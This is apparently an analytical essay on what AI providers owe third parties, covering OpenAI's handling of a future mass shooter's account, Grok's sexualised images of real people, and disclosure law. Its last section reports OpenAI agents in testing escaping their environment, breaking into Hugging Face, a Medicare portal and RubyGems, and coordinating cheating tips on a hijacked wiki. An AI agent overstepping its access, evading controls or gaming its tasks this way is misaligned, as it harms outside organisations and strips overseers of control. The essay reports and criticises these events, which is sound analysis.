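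O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, even if the plaintiffs see it as an admission of fault. This is partly so that companies are not afraid to make improvements.

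The timing of the change may hurt OpenAI more than the change itself. In late February O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to relax its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Rechecking the most serious cases would have been a limited task, and could have led OpenAI to give Van Rootselaar's name to the RCMP before February. A provider that changes its criteria for what counts as dangerous should probably apply the new ones to users it has already reviewed.

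OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the current procedure. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They then dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's 2025 wording also included "imminent" and "credible", so the change is in how much evidence the company needs before it applies those terms.

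OpenAI wrote both versions of this threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines these companies' safety systems except people who profit from the technology. He also criticised the lack of a requirement to report violent threats. European law already requires online platforms to report suspected crimes that threaten life. An outside rule would at least spare companies from having to choose between a user's privacy and a stranger's safety according to their own interests, though it would not make individual cases easier to judge.

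### Was a ban enough?

Banning the account was a sensible way to stop ChatGPT from helping Van Rootselaar, but it did little to protect anyone from her. She opened another account, and the ban may even have left OpenAI worse informed, because its staff had reviewed the first account but did not know the second existed. *Tarasoff* also suggests that the ban was not enough. Poddar's doctors did far more than OpenAI, since they called the police and tried to have him confined, but the court still let the parents' claim against them proceed.

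The obvious further step was to call the RCMP. British Columbia claims that one call "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but the plaintiffs would have to show that a call probably would have prevented it, and police do not always act usefully on an accurate warning, as the campus police showed when they released Poddar. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. To decide what a call in June would have achieved, a court would need to know what the police already knew about Van Rootselaar, whether they could have removed any guns from her reach, and whether a doctor would have seen her. OpenAI seems to be preparing to argue that a call might not have prevented the shooting. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September the company asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia because they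 involve the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools".

The province also complains about OpenAI's conduct after the shooting. It was preparing to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general said the company had refused the government's request for the chat history. OpenAI did give investigators some assistance by sharing the second account with the police.

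### Victims without names, and one who came forward

Poddar named the woman he meant to kill. OpenAI says it knew of no specific intended victim, and Lior expects this to be common because people often discuss violence with a chatbot in general terms. Courts that have extended *Tarasoff* to other settings disagree about how to treat such cases. Some require only that harm to somebody was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the danger and the particular victim. Under the broader test, students at the only secondary school in a small town might qualify if the chats pointed towards a school. Under the narrower test they might not, in which case the claims concerning them would fail even if OpenAI's staff had been certain that the user would shoot someone.

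Requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for warnings to victims than for reports to the police, because a therapist cannot warn an unknown person. To report Van Rootselaar, OpenAI needed only her identity or location, plus the reason for its concern. The RCMP could then have looked for possible targets by talking to her family and her school, which OpenAI was in no position to do. A legislature writing a reporting duty for AI providers could reasonably require a serious danger without requiring an identifiable victim.

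A separate suit against OpenAI, over stalking, does not have this problem, because the victim had reportedly warned the company about the user. If she can prove that, OpenAI had both names and did not have to guess whom the user might harm or find a threat among billions of messages. The company would still have had to check her story, since a jealous former partner could make the same complaint about an innocent user. But it could have compared the complaint with the user's chats, which neither she nor the police could do without its help. Even a court that thinks OpenAI had no duty to search for unknown victims in Tumbler Ridge could hold that a company must read, check and respond to a specific and credible warning it receives.

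### What the courts have decided so far

No court has yet decided whether an AI provider owes anyone a duty to warn. The consultant Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, noted in September that no court had applied such a duty to an AI company, and that British Columbia had brought its eight claims under California law. OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to tell the police. It filed that motion some weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has so far ruled on public access to the chats, declining on 3 December to seal them as a whole.

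If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, *Tarasoff* will lose much of its force, because Canadian judges may consider a California decision but need not follow it. According to the province's attorney general, the reason for suing in California is that OpenAI decided there not to report.

Lawsuits over other killings have not settled the matter either. On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its case against OpenAI. That ruling concerned whether the family could run two lawsuits in different courts at once, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's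 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can hardly make the first argument in the same form about Tumbler Ridge, where its own staff had considered a police referral. The Tumbler Ridge facts are among the more favourable a court will see for recognising a duty to warn based on *Tarasoff*. Section 230, the American statute that limits platforms' liability for what users post, may be a separate obstacle.

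### How many reports would be wrong?

Any duty to report dangerous users will also lead to reports about harmless ones. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 1,000 of them are planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 900 of those but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would then produce about 12,000 false flags. If the company sent every flag straight to the police, about 93 per cent of the reports would concern people who were not planning serious violence.

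Human review can change this greatly. The table shows what happens if reviewers read all 12,900 cases and forward some of them. The reviewers' accuracy is invented, like the other figures.

| Who decides on the report | Planners reported | Others reported | Reports that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 12,000 | 7% | 100 |
| Reviewers who pass on 90% of planners and 5% of others | 810 | 600 | 57% | 190 |
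| Reviewers who pass on 90% of planners and 1% of others | 810 | 120 | 87% | 190 |
| Strict reviewers who pass on 50% of planners and 0.1% of others | 450 | 12 | 97% | 550 |

The workload is manageable. At half an hour each, 12,900 cases take about 6,450 hours, or a week's work for some 160 people. The strict reviewers in the last row make almost no false reports, but they miss more than half of the people who are planning violence. A threshold such as "credible and imminent" moves a company towards these results. OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so it should expect to catch more attackers and to report more innocent people.

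Real reviewers may do worse than those in the table. The detector wrongly flags people whose chats look most like planning, such as crime novelists, people acting out violent stories and people describing a revenge they will never take, and these chats are likely to confuse a human reader too. Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and a reviewer has only the text. The results also depend on the number of real planners, which nobody knows. If there were 100 instead of 1,000, fewer than 1 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct, and the reviewers in the second row would be right in about 12 per cent of their reports instead of 57.

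OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly 15 a week, far fewer than in any row of the table. Either very few users are planning violence that OpenAI can detect, or its threshold is still strict. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that it gave no breakdown. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The number of referrals alone cannot show whether the threshold is too high or too low, so the reports would also need to include how many accounts reviewers examined and what the police found when they followed up.

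A wrongful report can do serious harm to the person reported. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who has only written a story, or who is in a mental health crisis and likely to react badly. The police may read private chats about illness, sex or family quarrels that have nothing to do with violence. Parents, an employer or a school may hear of the visit and keep suspecting the person after the police have dropped the matter. In a country where the police persecute dissidents or gay people, the chats could cause worse trouble than the suspicion that led to the report. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit. Other users would hear of such cases, and some who have violent thoughts they do not want to act on might stop telling a chatbot about them, and so miss its advice to get help.

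These drawbacks are a good reason not to require a report whenever software raises a flag, but a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025. People had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, and if the plaintiffs are right about the investigators, it was one of the few that specialists thought the police should see. A duty to report only those accounts would produce few false reports. It could also allow for mild responses, such as a call from a local officer or a visit with a mental health nurse, so that a mistaken report does less harm to the person reported.

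## Sexual images of real people made with Grok

When a user makes a sexual image of a real person, the provider holds a picture of the victim, whereas Jesse Van Rootselaar may never have told ChatGPT whom she meant to kill. The largest known case involves Grok, a model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. Grok made the images and X distributed them, so one corporate group had both the users' requests and the resulting posts. xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July.

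### What users did, and how often

From December 2024, paying X users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok's account would post the result as a reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A year later, X opened image generation to everyone. On 29 December 2025, it added a feature for altering real photos, Newswav reports, and users began using it to undress strangers in photos, some of them children, putting them in bikinis and sexual poses.

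X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it added technical barriers against undressing people in images. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* also lists a block on the feature in places where such images are illegal. But the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

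The best-known estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used AI-assisted analysis to class 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, then scaled the result up to three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the analysis may also have misjudged some ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) is therefore too confident when it refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

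The New York Times used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand, according to its article in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record (2026). It estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, which is lower than CCDH's estimate partly because the Times counted only images of women. Neither estimate is a count of victims, because Grok could make many images of one person and CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits.

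### What regulators asked for

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned xAI's tools. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. That case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok.

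According to the Washington State Attorney General, 35 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to xAI demanding that it make Grok incapable of producing such images, eliminate the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users control whether Grok can edit their content. They did not ask xAI to notify the people in the pictures.

### The lawsuits

Musk holds users responsible. He wrote in a post, quoted by Gizmodo, that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The company said in a November statement that such users were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s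 SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

The users are to blame, but more than one party can be liable for the same harm. xAI's part is also hard to describe as a mere failure to help, since its software generated the images and Grok's account published them. The circumvention argument may be fair for images made after the January restrictions, but it is much weaker for early January, when, according to the plaintiffs, users got the images simply by asking.

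The first class action began on 23 January in California. Hendrix (2026) reports that the lead plaintiff had posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Her lawyers call Grok a defective product and say that restricting it to subscribers merely "monetized" the abuse, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. A defective design claim has an advantage over the claims in the Tumbler Ridge cases because it does not depend on whether an employee knew about a particular user.

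No court has decided whether xAI is liable to these plaintiffs, and much of the dispute has been over where they may sue. Three of the four have X accounts, and X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas. xAI tried to apply those terms, which cover a woman's posting of her own photos, to her lawsuit over what a stranger did to them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined to pause or move the case on 28 September. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the plaintiffs may also remain anonymous because the court found their fear of retaliation reasonable.

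Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over nude images of herself, including some from her childhood. The judge refused her an immediate order against xAI, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026), and in July refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI is suing her for breaking its terms of service by going to court in New York.

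Three Tennessee teenagers brought another class action, which two more plaintiffs joined in July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) lists their claims: producing child sexual abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (harm to the community at large). The first claim goes furthest because it treats the provider as the maker of the image. The plaintiffs have also sued Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models, because one perpetrator used an app that relied on its tools. Because its models are open-weight, Stability AI could hardly have warned anyone, but the plaintiffs say it could have released a model less able to make such images.

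Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Both allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, and that Virginia also wants restitution for consumers. These remedies may not help every victim. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* (Virginia Attorney General) presents the case as justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts, a group that excludes a woman who has never used X but whose former husband uploads her photo to the Grok app.

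### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American remedy is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images on request. In a signed request, the person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, must identify the image, explain where to find it, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces these removal rules, but the Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores a request.

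The removal rules apply to websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, such as X, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. They do not apply to email or internet access providers. If a man makes an image in the Grok app and keeps it on his phone, no platform has published it, so the victim cannot request its removal under the Act.

The definition of an intimate image is also narrow. It covers exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses and women's nipples, bodily sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, so the definition may not cover them. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok published pictures showing her in lingerie, without her hijab, or with insults written on her forehead. These may have humiliated her as much as a nude image would, but the Act might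 not entitle her to have them removed.

### The European ban

The European Union's ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to the AI system rather than the published image. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it prohibits systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. General image tools remain lawful if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

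A ban like this can protect people who would never have found the images of themselves, because it aims to stop those images from being made. It does less for someone whose image already exists, since a fine does not compensate her and the ban does not require the provider to tell her anything. Bikini pictures again seem not to be covered. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

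Minnesota has had a similar law since August, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, but the court has not yet decided whether it is constitutional.

### Victims who do not know

Removal on request works only for people who know about the image. The three plaintiffs with X accounts quickly found the images of themselves and reported them. The fourth, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, heard on 26 February that the police had arrested her father. She alleges that he had used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Nobody had shared those images on X, so she could not have found them there.

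Even a victim who finds an image may be unable to tell whether the platform has removed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Al-Khatahtbeh says she reported images of herself around 2 January and that X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. If that is true, reporting the images mainly stopped her from checking whether they were still up. A platform should at least tell the victim which posts it has deleted and whether it found copies.

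Some people would learn of the images sooner if the provider notified them. For edits made on X, this would often need no face recognition, because when Grok edits a photo from someone's post, X knows which account posted it. X could automatically send the account holder a link to the result and a button to remove it. The account holder might be a parent or a newspaper rather than the person in the photo, but would often know how to reach that person. People who had asked Grok to edit their own pictures could ignore the message. Asking permission before the edit would be better still, and is roughly what the attorneys general wanted when they asked for user control.

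A photo uploaded to the Grok app is much harder to trace to the person in it. Face recognition could identify some of these people, but xAI would need a searchable collection of named faces, mostly of people who had never dealt with the company. Each match would create a record linking a named person to a sexual image. A thief or a curious employee could misuse those records, and a wrong match would send one woman's image, or news of it, to another woman. These privacy risks seem to outweigh the benefit of warning the people pictured.

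Providers could find some victims in less intrusive ways. A user may type the person's name in the request. People could also register their own photos as hashes, short codes computed from an image that can be used to recognise copies without storing the picture. StopNCII, a British service, already takes hashes of intimate images, computed on the person's own device. If it accepted ordinary portraits too, a provider could compare uploads with the list, refuse to edit a match and pass an alert through the service without learning who the person was. This would miss any photo the person had not registered.

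Many victims in the lawsuits knew the person who made the images, so investigators who find the user can often find the victim. The police or a support organisation may also be better placed than xAI to tell the victim, since an abuser might read an email to a family address first and destroy the evidence. American providers must already report suspected child sexual abuse material, which gives the police a starting point in cases involving children, but they have no similar duty for images of adults.

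Some adults might prefer not to learn of an image that its maker never showed anyone. A provider could reasonably prioritize images that someone has published or used as a threat, since the victim can still do something about those.

### What could help after the image is gone

Deleting an image does not stop a user from making another. One plaintiff says Grok published at least six altered pictures of her in two days. A woman in Wyoming, Jane Doe 4 in the Tennessee teenagers' case, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph, taken when she was about 11. A rule against identical copies would not catch 7,000 different images. If xAI had stored a hash of the original photograph after the first confirmed misuse, it could have refused to edit that photograph again. He could have switched to another photograph, so this kind of block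 would only supplement general safeguards. Only the provider can apply it, because a website that hosts the results never receives the original.

Victims may also need evidence that removal would destroy. xAI could preserve the source photo, the request, the output, the time and the account details in a restricted archive before X deletes the post. If the image shows a child, xAI should give the material to the authorities and not send copies to the victim. An adult victim might want a record she can use in court, but she should not have to receive the image again to prove what happened.

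A victim also needs the user's name to sue. X accounts can be anonymous, and Al-Khatahtbeh says several anonymous accounts asked for images of her. A court can order a company to disclose who is behind an account, after checking that the request does not come from a stalker posing as a victim. The order is useful only if the company has kept the records and answers promptly.

Jane Doe 4's lawyers allege that xAI failed to give her the help a victim would need or to give investigators what they requested. They say it sent one report, without any of the images, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and withheld the stepfather's IP address despite repeated official requests. The company did not respond to a request for comment on these allegations. The lawyers say that by the time police searched the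 stepfather's devices, he had traded the images with other people online.

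## Attacks by OpenAI's own agents, and reports that go to governments

In 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked outsiders during the company's training and tests, with no user involved, unlike in the cases discussed so far. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and into an Australian government portal. They also took over a German wiki and appear to have attacked RubyGems, which distributes free software written in the Ruby language. The case for notifying the targets is strongest here, because OpenAI had no customer's privacy to protect and knew that none of the targets had agreed to a test. But only Hugging Face is known to have heard from OpenAI within days of the company finding out.

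### Who knew, and when

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. Agents stuck on their tasks escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff found the agents after an alert on 19 July. The next day they connected the agents to an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI.

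OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. The company says the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It could then have stopped the agents, which would have been better than any warning.

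The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. On 28 July, eight days after tracing the attack to its agents, OpenAI said it would notify the owners of those services (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the 11 May attack to OpenAI's agents, based only on the packages the attackers uploaded. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents used tricks similar to those of the wiki agents, which OpenAI has confirmed were its own. The RubyGems agents tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw that RubyGems patched more than two months later. Kitts and his co-authors do not know whether the theft worked. OpenAI could presumably find out from its logs, and in May it could have used them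 to tell RubyGems which flaw to fix.

The researchers say that when their report came out on 11 September, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, writes that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs or had found it and kept quiet. The first would be a failure of monitoring, while the second would mean that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the attack and withheld it from the victim.

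The German wiki, DseWiki, was a largely dormant site about programming that anyone could edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made over 15,000 edits there in about two months, swapping tips on cheating in their tasks. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so outside researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI contacting the moderators, who had been cleaning up after the agents by hand.

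OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued goals nobody intended, and the Hugging Face incident as a security matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, since Hugging Face suffered a security breach and the wiki did not. But the distinction is between two kinds of problem inside OpenAI. The wiki's moderators had strangers' software on their site either way, and a short email telling them whose it was would have taken almost no effort.

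On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented this internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later.

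| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Not known | Not before 11 September, according to the researchers | Attack: 12 May. OpenAI's apparent role: 11 September |
| German wiki | About two months, into June | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | No notice reported | 4 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
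| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, with early signs in late May | 20 July | Attack: 16 July. OpenAI's role: 21 July |

### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI's message was a five-paragraph email from its security team, sent to an inbox for security tips from the public. Landymore (2026) quotes it at length in *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*. OpenAI reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity". A model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. It recommended that the agency investigate the flaw, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

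The email gave the victim much of what it needed by identifying the affected service, describing what the model did and offering help. Its main fault was presenting a break-in as a software flaw. It reads like the reports that security researchers send to software makers, for which OpenAI has an established procedure in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. In July, before it knew of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reported one such flaw to the maker of a program its agents exploited. It seems to have had no comparable procedure for telling an organisation that an OpenAI agent had been inside its systems.

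Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. Staff saw the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, began testing the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), so the offer of a briefing went unused for 12 days. The agency was slow too, though it might have acted faster if the subject line had said that OpenAI's agent had broken into its server. OpenAI also had better contacts than a public inbox. Sam Altman met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that month but, according to Marles, did not mention the matter.

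The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

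Hugging Face struggled to get help during the attack, when it did not know who was behind it, though OpenAI later contributed to its technical report. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models against the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Assistance could therefore include a quick way for confirmed victims to use providers' models without the usual restrictions on security work.

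### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such events, and it published them on 16 September. Under the rules, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then sort it. OpenAI publishes a case that needs no further work within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally include those involving third parties, take longer and have no stated deadline. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leaders.

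These deadlines are for telling the public. Neither Fried and Sabin nor Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) mentions a deadline for telling victims, or a promise of evidence or compensation. Cases with a victim outside OpenAI are the most likely to be put on the slowest track. There are good reasons to delay publication in these cases, because a public report can reveal a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed, but they do not justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

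The framework is also voluntary. In one of the first six cases published under it, a model searched public code for other people's API keys and tried to use them. Neither article mentions whether OpenAI told the owners of the keys.

### Incident reports under AI laws

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents to public authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that governments need such reports to learn from what goes wrong after release, because checks beforehand will miss some dangers.

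| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
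| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

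None of them requires the developer to tell the victim.

The European rules have the widest reach. Nolan attributes the shortest and longest deadlines to Article 55, but they come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed. Under the code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a European agency and the five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to Brussels by 17 August. The AI Act would still have let it wait until 10 September or later to tell the agency.

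The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps. First, the wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so it fits none of the code's categories well. Second, Article 55 applies to models on the market, but OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The second gap may be smaller than it looks, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part in the attack and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

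California's law covers unreleased models but sets a much higher bar for harm. A developer must report if someone steals or alters a model, or if control over a model is lost, and this leads to death or injury. It must also report if a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning that a single incident of certain listed kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it must report if a model deceives the developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This last category is closest to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on a test and posed no risk on that scale. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws would not cover these events at all.

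Ordinary misuse by users mostly falls outside the American laws too. The extortion of 17 organisations with Claude killed nobody and, on the published figures, involved far less than $1 billion. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people besides the attacker. In Europe, harm can count if the model led to it directly or indirectly, whoever was giving the instructions, so a serious break-in by a user could qualify. The report would still go to officials. They could pass on a warning, but the Act does not require them to, and the victim may have no way of knowing that a report exists. A simple improvement would be for the reporting form to ask when the provider told the victim, or why it had not.

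American prosecutors have also reacted without these laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion and any earlier ones, and to stop tests of that kind until it could run them safely. They warned that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Preserved logs would help a victim who later sues, but the attorneys general did not ask OpenAI in the letter to tell the owners of the four accounts what had happened.

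### What carries over to misuse by users

The faults in the Medicare notice would be faults in any notice. A provider that finds a user has broken into a clinic's network should write to someone who will read the message that day, say first that there was a break-in, and send what it has found before the investigation is finished.

OpenAI's search of its old records is also a useful precedent. By 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A provider that discovers a new kind of attack by one user could search other users' traffic for the same pattern and warn the targets it finds. It would have to search quickly. OpenAI normally keeps its logs of customers' API use for only 30 days, and 55 days passed between the Medicare break-in and the date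 by which OpenAI had documented it, so the evidence might have been gone if a customer's agent had done the same thing.

Other parts of the comparison depend on OpenAI being the actor. It could hand over its agents' full records without exposing anybody's private messages, and it could stop every agent at once, while a banned user can go elsewhere. It also has a weaker defence in court, because the rule that there is no duty to rescue a stranger does not help a company whose own software did the damage in its own tests. Some would make the company strictly liable. When a user directs the attack, the victim must first persuade a court that the provider's conduct added to the danger.

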